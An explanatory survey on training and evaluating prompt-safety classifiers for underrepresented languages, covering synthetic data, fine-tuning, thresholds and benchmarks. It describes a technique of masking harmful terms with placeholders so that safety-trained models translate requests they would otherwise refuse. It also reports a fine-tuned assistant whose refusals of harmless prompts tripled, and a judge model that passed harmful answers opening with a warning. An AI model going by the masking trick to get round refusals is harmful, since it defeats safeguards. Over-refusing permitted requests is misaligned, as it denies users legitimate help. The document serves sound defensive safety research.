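A separate labelling agent then judges the finished prompt without relying on the intended label. It reasons about the prompt ten times from scratch and each time picks one of five grades, which count as 0 (safe), 0.25, 0.5 (sensitive), 0.75 and 1 (harmful). The harm score is the average grade. A score below 0.33 means safe, a score above 0.66 means harmful, and anything between means sensitive. If, to invent a case, the agent picks 0.5 four times, 0.75 three times and 1 three times, the score is

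(4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 0.725,

and the label is harmful. Tasawong and colleagues use ten passes because a model that reasons once tends to be overconfident about borderline cases. The method is over a hundred times slower than an ordinary guard model, which is acceptable for labelling a dataset once but not for screening live messages.

The software discards a prompt if the agent's label differs from the intended one or if the prompt does not fit the intended culture. It also removes examples that a very simple classifier can label with confidence just from which words occur in them. Synthetic safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a model could score well by learning that difference without learning anything about harm. After these steps, 870,000 examples per language remained.

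Thirty-two native speakers then reviewed 100 examples each. They rated 79.51% as good in both writing and label, and 12.25% as correctly labelled but borderline in writing. Even after filtering, the other 8.24% were poor in both, more than twice the 3.4% in the invented example. Most of the poor ones were in Burmese, where the generator mixed in Thai and English. Only four of the 32 reviewers worked on Burmese, so at least a third of the examples they saw must have been poor. Direct generation therefore works worst in the languages that the generating model handles least well.

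On SEA-SafeguardBench, a cultural safety test by the same researchers, the 12-billion-parameter SEA-Guard had the best average AUPRC for both prompts and responses. AUPRC summarises precision at every level of recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The results table gives SEA-Guard 80.0 for prompts and 74.3 for responses, while the text gives 79.5 and 75.2. Either way, its lead was small, since the largest ShieldGemma scored 78.0 on prompts and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 72.8 on responses.

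SEA-Guard's lead was wider over classifiers trained on translations. On the harder of the test's two groups of cultural prompts, in Southeast Asian languages, it scored 61.7, while the two larger PolyGuard models scored about 41. The data may not explain the whole gap, because the models also have different starting points. SEA-Guard's score is also still weak compared with its 99.0 on the easier group.

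Tasawong and colleagues tested SEA-Guard on SEALS, a set of prompts that Google Translate translated from English and no human checked. In Southeast Asian languages, SEA-Guard scored 96.9 and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 94.4, although SEA-Guard was trained without general safety data. The paper did not compare SEA-Guard directly with SEALGuard.

### Why harmful prompts need safe counterparts

A classifier that sees the word "malware" only in harmful examples will learn to flag the word. It will have high recall, but it will also flag a security engineer's question about how to remove malware. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the most systematic attempt to prevent this.

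The developers wrote a detailed list of harms with 2,416 narrow harmful subcategories. For each one, they created a paired counterfactual, a safe prompt that covers the same topic and shares much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose. The arson subcategory, for example, lists words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point", and its safe counterparts concern fire investigation and forensic detection. Because the same words appear in both harmful and safe prompts, the classifier has to rely on what the user wants.

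The safe prompt must take one of nine angles, such as legal, historical, clinical or journalistic, and refer to real statutes, cases or incidents. About 3% of these references had errors when checked against search results. Each safe prompt also states that the answer must not include operational detail, because a "safe" example that asked for instructions would teach the classifier to allow such requests.

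Of the 1.26 million examples in the release, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are safe prompts close to a harmful topic, and 17.2% are ordinary requests about topics such as schoolwork, programming and daily life. The ordinary requests are included because a classifier that has seen too few of them can flag everyday messages as harmful.

In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers now translate both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair, so every language has examples of both. Some imbalance remains because translation models refuse to translate between 5% and 20% of the harmful prompts in a typical language, and more in low-resource ones.

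The smaller HaloGuard model's headline F1 of 90.9 is an average over seven mainly English benchmarks. It reflects the whole training recipe, so it does not show how much the pairs or the translated data contributed.

### When the generator refuses

Safety-trained models tend to refuse to write or translate harmful text, even when the purpose is to train a classifier. The CultureGuard team chose tools that do not refuse, and the HaloGuard developers detect refusals and delete them. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, keep most of the harmful content out of the generator's input.

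In an invented example, the English seed is a request for instructions to make a named drug at home. A model replaces the drug's name with a label, so the request becomes how to make ILLICIT SUBSTANCE at home. This template is vague enough for a model to translate without refusing. A second model checks the translation, and the generator then replaces the label with a drug's name in the target language.

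Neuwinger and colleagues fill the gap in each template in three ways. Generic harmful terms produce a harmful prompt, and harmless terms produce a safe prompt with otherwise the same wording. The third filling comes from a "cultural card", a list of local groups, organisations, events and institutions that a model writes for each language. The generator picks a term from the card that fits the template. Each seed gets three templates per language, and each template gets up to five generic harmful fillings. From 2,500 English seeds, the method produced well over a million prompts in 44 languages (1.8 million by the larger of the paper's two counts). The prompts cover only the topics in those seeds.

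Every prompt inherits its label from its English seed or from the type of filling. The local term can make this label inaccurate. For example, the name of a violent extremist group may turn a mildly harmful request into a severe one. The safe labels are a bigger concern. In 600 judgements by native or fluent speakers across 11 languages, the raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the safe ones. Some prompts labelled safe could be harmful in a particular situation, and softened versions of harmful requests often still read as harmful. A classifier trained on these labels might learn to let through requests that native speakers consider harmful. An assistant should also answer about a tenth of the safe prompts only in part, and these don't clearly fit either label of a two-label classifier.

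Neuwinger and colleagues used the corpus to train assistants, not classifiers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on it cut the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 15.9% to 1.7% on one test, but raised the share of harmless prompts it refused from 4.5% to 14.1%. A further round of training brought that share back down to 5.3%. Whether the corpus would improve a classifier is untested.

Local terms seem to add something that translation misses. Prompts with local terms got past the assistants about as often as otherwise identical prompts with generic terms, but the two versions succeeded on different requests more often than on the same ones. This suggests training a classifier on both kinds of prompt.

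### Can a small model outperform the model that wrote its data?

A large model that can write labelled examples in Welsh can also classify Welsh text itself. Training a smaller model on those examples can save money, and *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the smaller model can also classify text better than the large one. The tests covered sentiment, topic and the intent behind a request, plus sarcasm in English, but not safety.

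The researchers grouped 11 languages as low-resource (Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh), medium-resource (Hebrew, Indonesian, Swahili and Thai) and high-resource (English and German). They gave Llama 3 70B ten human-labelled examples for each label in each language, and it wrote 200 new ones per label. The model also checked its own output, and the researchers reviewed a subset by hand. They drew training sets ranging from 10 examples to the full set (400 for a task with two labels), and used them to fine-tune an encoder, to fine-tune small language models, and as examples in the small models' instructions. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different random choices.

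On average over the three main tasks, about 50 synthetic examples were enough for the small models to beat Llama 3 70B. The paper's introduction gives about 20 for low- and medium-resource languages and 100 for high-resource ones. With all the synthetic data, the fine-tuned encoder beat Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 13 points in the low-resource languages, but by only 5 to 6 points in English and German. The fine-tuned small language models gained 18 points in the low-resource languages and 11 in English and German.

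Results differed widely by task, which the averages don't show. For intent, which has ten labels, small models beat the large model with as few as 10 examples. For sentiment, which has two, the fine-tuned encoder never beat the large model. It came close in the low-resource languages only with all 400 examples, and stayed about 5 points behind in the high-resource ones. Pecher and colleagues think large models are pretrained on so much sentiment data that a small model has little to add.

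Prompt safety has two labels, like sentiment, but the boundary between them depends on a policy that the large model may not have seen, so it is hard to predict which pattern prompt safety would follow. Llama 3 70B is also a 2024 model, and the strongest current models would be harder for a small classifier to beat. The AfriGuard test showed that they already separate safe from harmful prompts well in several African languages.

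Increasing the synthetic data from 150 to 200 examples sometimes lowered accuracy in both the low- and high-resource groups. The encoder tended to overfit to quirks of the generated examples, and some training runs ended with accuracy below chance. With very few examples, synthetic data was about as useful as human-labelled data, but its benefit soon levelled off as the sets grew, while human-labelled data kept helping. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to the lower variety of the generated text.

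## How is a classifier fine-tuned on one language?

A developer with labelled prompts in the target language must decide how much of an existing model to retrain. Training a small add-on and leaving the model unchanged takes the least compute. Retraining a whole encoder takes more, and adapting a guard model of several billion parameters takes the most.

### A small head on frozen embeddings

An embedding model is an encoder trained to produce general-purpose vectors. It turns each training prompt into a vector once, and training then fits only a small classifier, called a head, that computes the harm score from the vector. For a vector of 3,072 numbers, the simplest head has 3,073 parameters, one weight for each number and one constant.

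*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of this type that the Singapore government uses to screen text in its AI services. Its vectors come from an OpenAI embedding model, and its head has about 850,000 parameters. The team trained it on 26,207 texts, mostly comments in Singlish, the local English that mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Retraining takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

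The head can only use distinctions that the vectors already contain, so its performance depends heavily on the embedding model. With the same type of head, the best of six embedding models had an F1 of 88.1 on a Singlish test, and the next best had 64.2. OpenAI's model is closed, so the team may have to retrain and retest the head whenever OpenAI changes it.

### Full training of an encoder

Full training updates the encoder's weights along with the new head, so its vectors adapt to the safety task. Encoders are small enough to train on one or two graphics processors (GPUs). *PL-Guard* trained HerBERT, the Polish encoder, on two 40-gigabyte GPUs in five passes over the data.

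A developer can also freeze some layers and train the rest. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) froze 4 of the encoder's 12 layers in *Baszta*, another Polish classifier built on HerBERT. Compared with that setup, average F1 on a hard set of 520 Polish prompts was 3.8 points lower when they froze all 12 layers and trained only the head, and 5.2 points lower when they froze none. These differences are small for a test of this size, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same test prompts.

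### LoRA on a guard model

Fully training an 8-billion-parameter guard model takes far more memory. At two bytes each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes. For each weight, the training program also stores a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weight) and usually two running averages, which brings the total to about 64 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. *PL-Guard* split this work across a cluster.

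LoRA avoids most of the extra memory. It keeps each large weight matrix *W* fixed and adds a correction made from two small matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

If *W* is 4096 × 4096, then *A* is *r* × 4096 and *B* is 4096 × *r*. The rank *r* sets the size of *A* and *B*, and the constant α scales the correction. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* have 2 × 16 × 4096 = 131,072 numbers to train, which is 1/128 of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*.

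*A* compresses the layer's 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers, and *B* expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the correction can change the output in only 16 independent directions. *B* normally starts at zero, so the model behaves as before when training begins. After training, the developer can add the correction to *W*, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

LoRA can fall short of full training when the model also has to learn the language. Zamir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter general model further on 433 million tokens of text, including real and translated Chichewa, a language of Malawi. The original model averaged 40.0 on Chichewa tests. LoRA raised the average to 43.6 with a rank of 64 and 49.6 with a rank of 512, while full training raised it to 51.8. Learning to separate safe from harmful prompts in a language the model already handles should require a smaller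 change, but they did not test this.

### Comparing the costs

Tan and colleagues tried all three methods on about 31,000 Singlish sentences before choosing one. The table gives F1 on their own test set and on the Singlish part of RabakBench, a publicly available safety test for Singapore.

| Method | Starting model | Hardware | Training time | Own test | RabakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on frozen embeddings | OpenAI embeddings | Ordinary processor | 60 seconds | 82.9 | 85.8 |
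| Full training of an encoder | Arctic Embed 2.0 | 16 GB GPU | 3 hours | 74.1 | 67.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Llama Guard 3 8B | 40 GB GPU | 16 hours | 82.1 | 89.8 |

The guard model scored 4 points higher on one test and less than a point lower on the other, which did not justify the cost for a team that wanted to retrain often. The encoder's poor result is probably due more to the particular model than to the method, since Arctic Embed was also among the weakest of the six embedding models when its weights were frozen.

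A head suits a team with few labels and no GPU, as long as good embeddings exist for its language. Full encoder training suits an operator that has a strong encoder for the language and wants fast screening on its own machines. An operator might choose a guard model to keep an existing list of harm categories, or because no small encoder handles the language well. All three can work with modest datasets. HerBERT did well with 6,487 annotated Polish examples, far fewer than the million or more used to train guard models such as PolyGuard.

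### The loss

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. The usual choice for a harm score *p* between 0 and 1 is binary cross-entropy:

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a safe one. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.2 adds 1.61, so the second prompt has more influence on training. For a guard model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct verdict, such as "unsafe".

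If most training prompts are safe, a classifier can reach a low loss while missing many of the harmful ones. The class-weighted form gives each class its own weight:

*L* = −[*w*₁ *y* log *p* + *w*₀ (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

In Tan and colleagues' training set, 87% of the texts are safe and 13% are unsafe. Setting the unsafe-class weight *w*₁ to 87/13 (about 6.7) and the safe-class weight *w*₀ to 1 would give both classes the same total weight. Tan and colleagues instead removed safe texts at random to raise recall.

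Weighting also changes how a score should be interpreted. If a prompt has a true probability *q* of being harmful, the score that minimises the weighted loss is *w*₁*q* / (*w*₁*q* + *w*₀(1 − *q*)). With the weights above, a prompt that has a 13% chance of being harmful gets a score of 0.5. The developer therefore has to choose the threshold again after changing the weights.

Górski and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare categories can make a classifier less robust. This weighting raised the average F1 on held-out data similar to the training set from 91.1 to 91.4, but lowered it on the 520 hard prompts from 69.9 to 65.6. The second difference could be chance, since the 95% interval around 69.9 runs from 49.3 to 79.7. But weighting clearly helped on only one of four other Polish tests and hurt on two.

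### Choosing the starting model

Pretraining on the target language teaches a model its vocabulary and grammar, but the quality of such models varies. Górski and colleagues compared four encoders on the hard Polish prompts. HerBERT had an average F1 of 60.1, two other Polish encoders had about 28, and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, had 15.8. Most underrepresented languages have no dedicated encoder, so a multilingual model is the only realistic choice. What it learns in fine-tuning may also transfer to related languages.

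An existing guard model is already trained for the safety task and has a list of harm categories. *PL-Guard* kept Llama Guard's 14 categories and instruction template and trained three models on the same 6,487 Polish examples. In separating safe from unsafe text, a Polish version of Llama with no earlier safety training had an F1 of 81.5, and Llama Guard had 88.9. The gap was much wider for naming the harm category (18.1 versus 56.3), probably because the Polish Llama gave inconsistent answers. HerBERT, also without earlier safety training, scored 92.7 and 53.4 on the two tasks, so a good Polish encoder helped at least as much as earlier safety training here.

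Llama Guard's head start shrinks as the training data grows. With about 150,000 examples, most of them machine-translated, the Polish Llama came within a point of Llama Guard on the safe-or-unsafe task.

Keeping the old categories also makes it harder to add data from elsewhere. The team wanted to use translated examples from WildGuard, an English safety dataset, but four of Llama Guard's categories had no counterpart in WildGuard's list, so they used only about 8,000 examples that fitted. Adding a local harm outside the 14 categories would be just as hard.

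### Setting the threshold

The developer sets the threshold using prompts held out from training, which should be in the target language. Suppose the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of safe prompts, and there are 400 safe held-out prompts. The developer sorts them by score and puts the threshold just below the 20th highest, so that exactly 20 are flagged, then measures recall at that threshold on the harmful held-out prompts. With only 400 safe prompts, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%, and the developer needs a fresh set of prompts to check it.

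The held-out set used to choose thresholds must contain enough safe text. Górski and colleagues first chose thresholds that maximised F1 on part of the hard Polish set, in which 505 of the 520 prompts concern crime. The resulting threshold for crime was 0.025, and the classifier flagged every safe text it was given. When they reset the thresholds on a balanced set, the false-alarm rate was 5.5%, but the average F1 on the hard prompts fell from 70.0 to 49.6.

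A threshold chosen on English data can fail on other text because scores may shift even when the ranking stays good. An early version of the Baszta classifier gave self-harm prompts an average score of 0.81 on familiar data but only 0.27 on the hard set. It still ranked self-harm prompts above the others 94% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would miss many of these prompts, but a lower one could catch them. The prompts in this example changed in style rather than language, but a classifier can also give less confident scores in a language it has seen little of.

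Thresholds set on English often fail in other languages, according to research on general decision models, which choose an answer and attach a confidence score. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set thresholds on English requests to a voice assistant, aiming to keep a 95% guarantee. For one model, the guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language settings. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), which also covers safety classifiers, reports that decisions under English-only thresholds are markedly less reliable for speakers of lower-resource languages, and that nothing alerts the user.

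Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language restores the error rate but does not make the model better at the language. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared English with 50 other languages on three models that handle a request only if their confidence is high enough. Even with each language's threshold set to target a 5% error rate, the share of requests the models handled was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

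### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on one language can make a model worse in others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Languages share the same weights, so an update that reduces the loss on Polish prompts may change weights the model also uses for Thai. Training only a classifier head on frozen embeddings leaves the embedding model unchanged, but the decision boundary the head learns may still suit only one language.

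The risk of catastrophic forgetting depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on large datasets were the most vulnerable. LoRA reduces the risk because it limits the directions in which the weights can move. However, *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* (2026) notes that a model can still forget if the new language requires a large change.

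A lower score in another language does not always mean that the model has lost the ability. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, concludes that almost nothing the models seemed to forget was really gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tests for this by training a bilingual model on one language only, then on both, and measuring how quickly the missing language returns. If it returns much faster than a new model can learn it, the first stage of training suppressed the language rather than erasing it. For a safety classifier, a simpler check is to compare AUC as well as F1. If English F1 drops but AUC does not, a new English threshold may be enough.

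One of three common ways to protect a classifier's English performance during fine-tuning is to mix English examples into the training data, so that an update that harms English raises the loss. Each language needs both safe and harmful examples, or the classifier may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of harm, as HaloGuard's developers found with non-Latin scripts. Tan and colleagues got their best results with 85% local text and 15% English. They left out some English datasets that lowered F1 by as much as 30%.

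A low learning rate makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, so the model stays closer to the original. *PL-Guard* used a rate of 0.00001 for HerBERT. Tan and colleagues used 0.00002 for Llama Guard, one-fifth of the rate they used for their small head. Neither paper reported how the rate affected results in other languages.

### Averaging the original and tuned weights

The third remedy takes place after training. The developer averages each weight of the tuned model with the same weight in the original:

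*W*(average) = (1 − λ)*W*(original) + λ*W*(tuned)

With λ = 0.5, the original and tuned models count equally. Averaging works only if the tuned model started from the original or both started from the same ancestor, because otherwise weights in the same position may have different functions. A new classification head has no counterpart in the original model, so the developer can average only the encoder and may need to refit the head.

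In *Less is More*, Navasardyan, Bughdaryan and colleagues (2026) tested equal averaging on a multilingual encoder for Armenian. They translated the titles and bodies of English Reddit posts into Armenian with Gemma 2, an open Google model, and trained the encoder to match each title with its body. Many translations were ungrammatical. The table shows results with 10,000 and 1 million of these pairs. The native set has 185 Armenian queries written by people, with matching documents, and MS MARCO is a set of web search questions that the researchers translated from English.

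| Encoder | Native retrieval | Translated MS MARCO | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.15 | 60.73 | 64.30 |
| 10,000 pairs | 79.35 | 77.69 | 76.06 |
| 10,000 pairs, averaged | 78.80 | 80.25 | 76.42 |
| 1 million pairs | 73.91 | 75.74 | 73.92 |
| 1 million pairs, averaged | 83.70 | 84.05 | 79.02 |

With 10,000 pairs, averaging raised the MS MARCO score from 77.69 to 80.25 but slightly lowered the scores on two of the four tests. It helped far more with 1 million pairs, where the tuned encoder had probably overfitted to the noisy translations. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces forgetting of other languages. They did not measure this, because they tested each encoder only on tasks in the language they had tuned it on, Armenian or, in a smaller experiment, Georgian. The study is also about retrieval (finding the right document for a query), not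 safety. A score that depends on a threshold may respond differently to averaging.

Zamir and colleagues measured the effect on other languages, though in chat models. Their 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model was better in Chichewa than the general chat model but worse in many other languages. Averaging the two models, with a weight of 0.6 on the Chichewa model, recovered most of the lost performance and kept most of the gain in Chichewa. On ToxiGen, an English toxicity test, the general model scored 81.5, the Chichewa model 42.5 and the average 77.6. The Chichewa model's lower score is not purely due to forgetting, because it started from a version of Gemma 3 that had not yet been through Google's chat training.

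### Did a guard model forget English?

*PL-Guard* directly measures how training a safety classifier on Polish affects its performance in English. The team retrained all the weights of Llama Guard 3 8B on Polish data and tested it on the English version of WildGuard's test set, mainly on chatbots' replies. The original model's F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, was 78.9. It rose to 79.6 after training on the 6,487 annotated Polish examples, to 80.3 with the translated WildGuard data added, and to 83.6 with the Polish part of PolyGuard's data added as well. These scores contradict a sentence in the paper stating that the original model did better in English.

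The larger gains may come from familiarity with the test's source, because much of the added Polish data consists of translations of WildGuard's training set. The 79.6 result does not have that problem, and it suggests that training on a few thousand Polish examples did not harm performance in English. The team did not test the other languages that Llama Guard 3 supports, such as Hindi and Thai. Performance in those languages may be more likely to suffer, because English is probably the best represented language in both the model's pretraining and its earlier safety training.

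## How is a classifier tested where native test prompts are scarce?

A sound test needs prompts that the classifier did not see in training, phrased the way people write in the target language and labelled by people who know its norms. Few underrepresented languages have such a set, so researchers translate English tests, generate prompts with a model, pay native speakers to write some, or label a sample of real messages.

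| Test prompts | What they can show | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | Whether the classifier does worse on the same request in another language | Local harms and natural phrasing |
| Synthetic | Performance on many topics, including rare harms, at low cost | Whatever the generating model gets wrong, above all if it also wrote the training data |
| Native | Performance on local harms in natural wording | How common each kind of request is among real users |
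| Real user traffic | How often the classifier flags ordinary users | Recall, because harmful prompts are rare |

Most tests use translated prompts. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks published since 2019. It finds that they often rely on prompts translated from English, and that average scores hide differences between languages.

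Even an accurately translated prompt can end up with the wrong label. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries translated over 6,000 English prompts. One prompt, meant to test for copyright violations, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese results by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. The request was therefore legal, and a classifier that correctly allowed it would be marked wrong if the original label were kept.

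Prompts written by native speakers have natural phrasing but still need labels for safe or harmful. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,717 short Kazakh prompts that native speakers wrote in the style of children and teenagers. Each has one of eleven topic labels, such as self-harm, family or health, but none is labelled safe or harmful. Many ask for help, and one asks whether it is normal to feel dizzy when standing up. In a sample, GPT-4o refused 5.5% of the family prompts and 53.8% of those about illegal goods and activities. Without safe-or-harmful labels, neither figure shows whether the model was too lax or too strict, and the same would be true of a classifier's flags.

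Real traffic works well for measuring false alarms, as Wróbel and colleagues did for their Polish classifier. Measuring recall takes far more annotation. If 1% of messages are harmful, annotators must read about 10,000 to find 100 harmful ones, and a recall of 85% measured on those 100 still has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

### Translations of one prompt in both training and test sets

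If a developer translates 1,000 English prompts into nine languages and sets aside a random 20% of the 10,000 rows for testing, an average of about seven of the nine other versions of each test prompt land in the training set. The chance that none does is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Because a multilingual model gives translations similar vectors, the classifier can label a Swahili test prompt by its resemblance to the French version it trained on. The test score then overstates the classifier's skill in Swahili, or its transfer from English, because part of the score comes from memorized prompts.

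The remedy is to split the data by source prompt, so that every version of a prompt ends up in the same split. *HaloGuard 1.0* does this strictly, grouping each base prompt with its translations, disguised variants and safe counterpart, then assigning the whole group to training, evaluation or test. The safe counterpart has to stay in the group because otherwise the test would partly measure whether the classifier remembers the topic, instead of whether it can judge the user's intent.

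Grouping inside one dataset does not remove overlap with an outside benchmark. HaloGuard's multilingual test, PolyGuardPrompts, has 29,325 items in 17 languages. That is 17 times the 1,725 prompts in WildGuard's English test set, so the benchmark contains only 1,725 distinct requests. HaloGuard's developers call it a true test on unfamiliar data because their own prompts came from a different English source. But they used 49,550 WildGuard records as style examples when generating those prompts. The records came only from published training data, so no test prompt should have leaked, but the benchmark is more familiar than the developers suggest.

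### Which languages get the largest test sets

The HaloGuard developers hold back a different share of the translated data for testing in each language, from 10% in well-resourced languages to 70% in those with the least text. They do this to measure performance where safety data is scarcest, rather than use nearly all of that data for training.

Holding back more prompts for testing makes the results more precise but leaves fewer for training. For example, a language might have 1,000 translated prompts, half of them harmful. Holding back 10% leaves 900 for training and 50 harmful prompts for testing, so a measured recall of 85% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Holding back 70% cuts the margin to about 4 points but leaves only 300 prompts for training. HaloGuard's developers list a high held-out share as one feature of the language groups where it performs worst.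 They publish no separate results for the seven African languages, which include some of the least resourced.

The results they do publish by language group seem to come from PolyGuardPrompts, although they present them as a separate internal evaluation. Weighting each group by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts reproduces the published averages:

| Group | Languages in PolyGuardPrompts | Safe prompts flagged | F1 |
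|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 22.1% | 87.1 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 3 | 22.5% | 86.4 |
| Arabic script | 1 (Arabic) | 22.9% | 85.9 |
| European | 10 | 16.2% | 89.8 |
| Indic | 1 (Hindi) | 68.5% | 66.2 |
| Southeast Asian | 1 (Thai) | 62.7% | 66.6 |
| **Weighted average** | 17 | 23.9% | 86.1 |

The figures are for the smaller HaloGuard model, and the same averaging weights also reproduce the larger model's averages. The developers find it reassuring that two multilingual evaluations both gave an F1 of 86.1. If this reconstruction is right, the two are the same evaluation, and the "Indic" and "Southeast Asian" results cover only Hindi and Thai.

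The size of the language gap also depends on which English prompts are used for comparison. On what appear to be the same prompts, the false-alarm rate is 22.1% in English and about the same in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. Only Hindi and Thai are clearly worse. The developers report that the rates in the first four languages are about five times as high as in English, but their English rate of 4.3% comes from seven other benchmarks.

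### Translated prompts and prompts about local culture

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, gave the same classifiers three kinds of prompt in seven Southeast Asian languages and in English.

The general set contains 600 items from three English benchmarks, translated with Google Translate and edited by native speakers. For the native-written set, speakers chose local topics, such as a festival or a public figure, and wrote one safe and one harmful prompt about each, in both English and their own language.

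The third set starts from 120 things that people should not do in a particular country. Templates turn each one into requests to promote it, explain how to do it or present it as acceptable. The prompts were written in English and then translated. Four annotators labelled each as safe, sensitive or harmful, and prompts without a clear majority became "sensitive". Criticism of the Thai royal family, for example, seemed safe to some annotators and unsafe to others. Sensitive prompts count as safe in scoring.

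The table shows AUPRC in the Southeast Asian languages. A classifier that guesses at random gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of harmful prompts, shown in the last row.

| Classifier | General, translated | Native-written | Things not to do | Things not to do, without sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.4 | 95.7 | 45.1 | 78.4 |
| PolyGuard 8B (Qwen version) | 85.2 | 94.9 | 40.0 | 72.4 |
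| Gemma 3 27B | 87.5 | 97.0 | 64.2 | 87.3 |
| *Share of harmful prompts* | 58% | 50% | 22% | 47% |

The classifiers did better on the native-written prompts than on the translated ones. The writers were asked to produce one plainly safe and one plainly harmful prompt on each subject, and local names did not mislead the classifiers when the intent was clear. So a test is not necessarily hard just because native speakers wrote its prompts.

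The average score across all the models was about 36 points lower on the prompts about things not to do than on the general set, in English as well as in the Southeast Asian languages. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of local norms and taboos. Some of the drop comes from the measure itself, because the share of harmful prompts also falls by 36 points, and a classifier with no skill would score that much lower too.

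Leaving out the sensitive prompts brings the harmful share to 47%, close to that of the native-written set. Llama Guard then scores 78.4, compared with 95.7 on the native-written prompts, so the remaining prompts are still harder, but by a much smaller margin. False-alarm rates, which do not depend on the harmful share, also show this difficulty. PolyGuard flagged 3.8% of the safe native-written prompts and 45.7% of the clearly safe prompts about things not to do.

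Tasawong and colleagues give little weight to the scores that exclude sensitive prompts, because they see these prompts as the central challenge of cultural safety. An operator does have to decide how to handle them, but a test that counts them all as safe penalises a classifier for flagging as harmful prompts that divided the annotators.

The country-level results are even less reliable. Only 16 of the 430 prompts about Myanmar are harmful. Each prompt appears in both English and Burmese, so these are about eight distinct requests. On the English versions, Llama Guard's AUPRC is 10.9 with the sensitive prompts included and 77.9 without them.

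The average gap between English and the Southeast Asian languages was similar in all three sets (5.7, 6.1 and 5.4 points). For these languages, carefully edited translations gave a fair estimate of the drop in performance from English. They did not reveal the problems with local norms, which also appeared when the prompts were in English.

Test results depend on the measure as well as the prompts. On the native-written prompts in Southeast Asian languages, the smallest ShieldGemma had an AUPRC of 90.6 and an F1 of 11.8. It generally ranked harmful prompts above safe ones, but scored nearly all the harmful ones below the usual threshold of 0.5.

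### When the benchmark's labels are wrong

HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their models disagreed with the labels of English benchmarks. They judged the label wrong in 731 cases and the model wrong in 648, and left 41 undecided. Nearly all the labels they judged wrong were on prompts labeled harmful that the model classified as safe, such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". They attributed 77% of disagreements of this kind to label errors, compared with 3% of those where the model flagged a prompt labeled safe.

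| HaloGuard, smaller model | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 90.9 | 95.3 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Safe prompts flagged | 4.3% | 3.2% |

If the corrections are right, the classifier missed harmful prompts a third as often as the raw score indicated. But the developers judged the labels against their own written policy, and some of the corrections reflect differences in policy. One Spanish prompt asks how to "stalk" a photo on Facebook. The developers relabelled it safe because looking at public photos is legal, but another operator might well disagree.

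The developers call the corrected figures conservative because they did not review every failure. But they reviewed no successes, which biases the figures in the model's favor. For example, if a model disagrees with 100 labels in a 1,000-prompt test and 50 of those labels are wrong, correcting them cuts its error rate from 10% to 5%. If 30 of the 900 labels it agreed with are also wrong, however, its true error rate is 8%. The other guard models' scores are uncorrected, so only HaloGuard's raw score of 90.9 is comparable with them.

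Translating a test set copies the same label errors into every language, so comparing results across languages does not reveal them. One wrong label in an English test becomes 17 wrong labels in PolyGuardPrompts.

### Model judges and human judges

Where native annotators are hard to find, a language model can supply the labels. Vij and colleagues describe an exercise that measured how far to trust such a model. Two open-weight chatbots answered the translated prompts in ten languages, then a third model and people who knew the language each judged whether the answers were acceptable.

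The judge model and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The amount of text available in a language did not reliably predict the disagreement rate, since the judge agreed with the humans more often in Swahili than in Japanese or French. In the most common type of disagreement, the chatbot's answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

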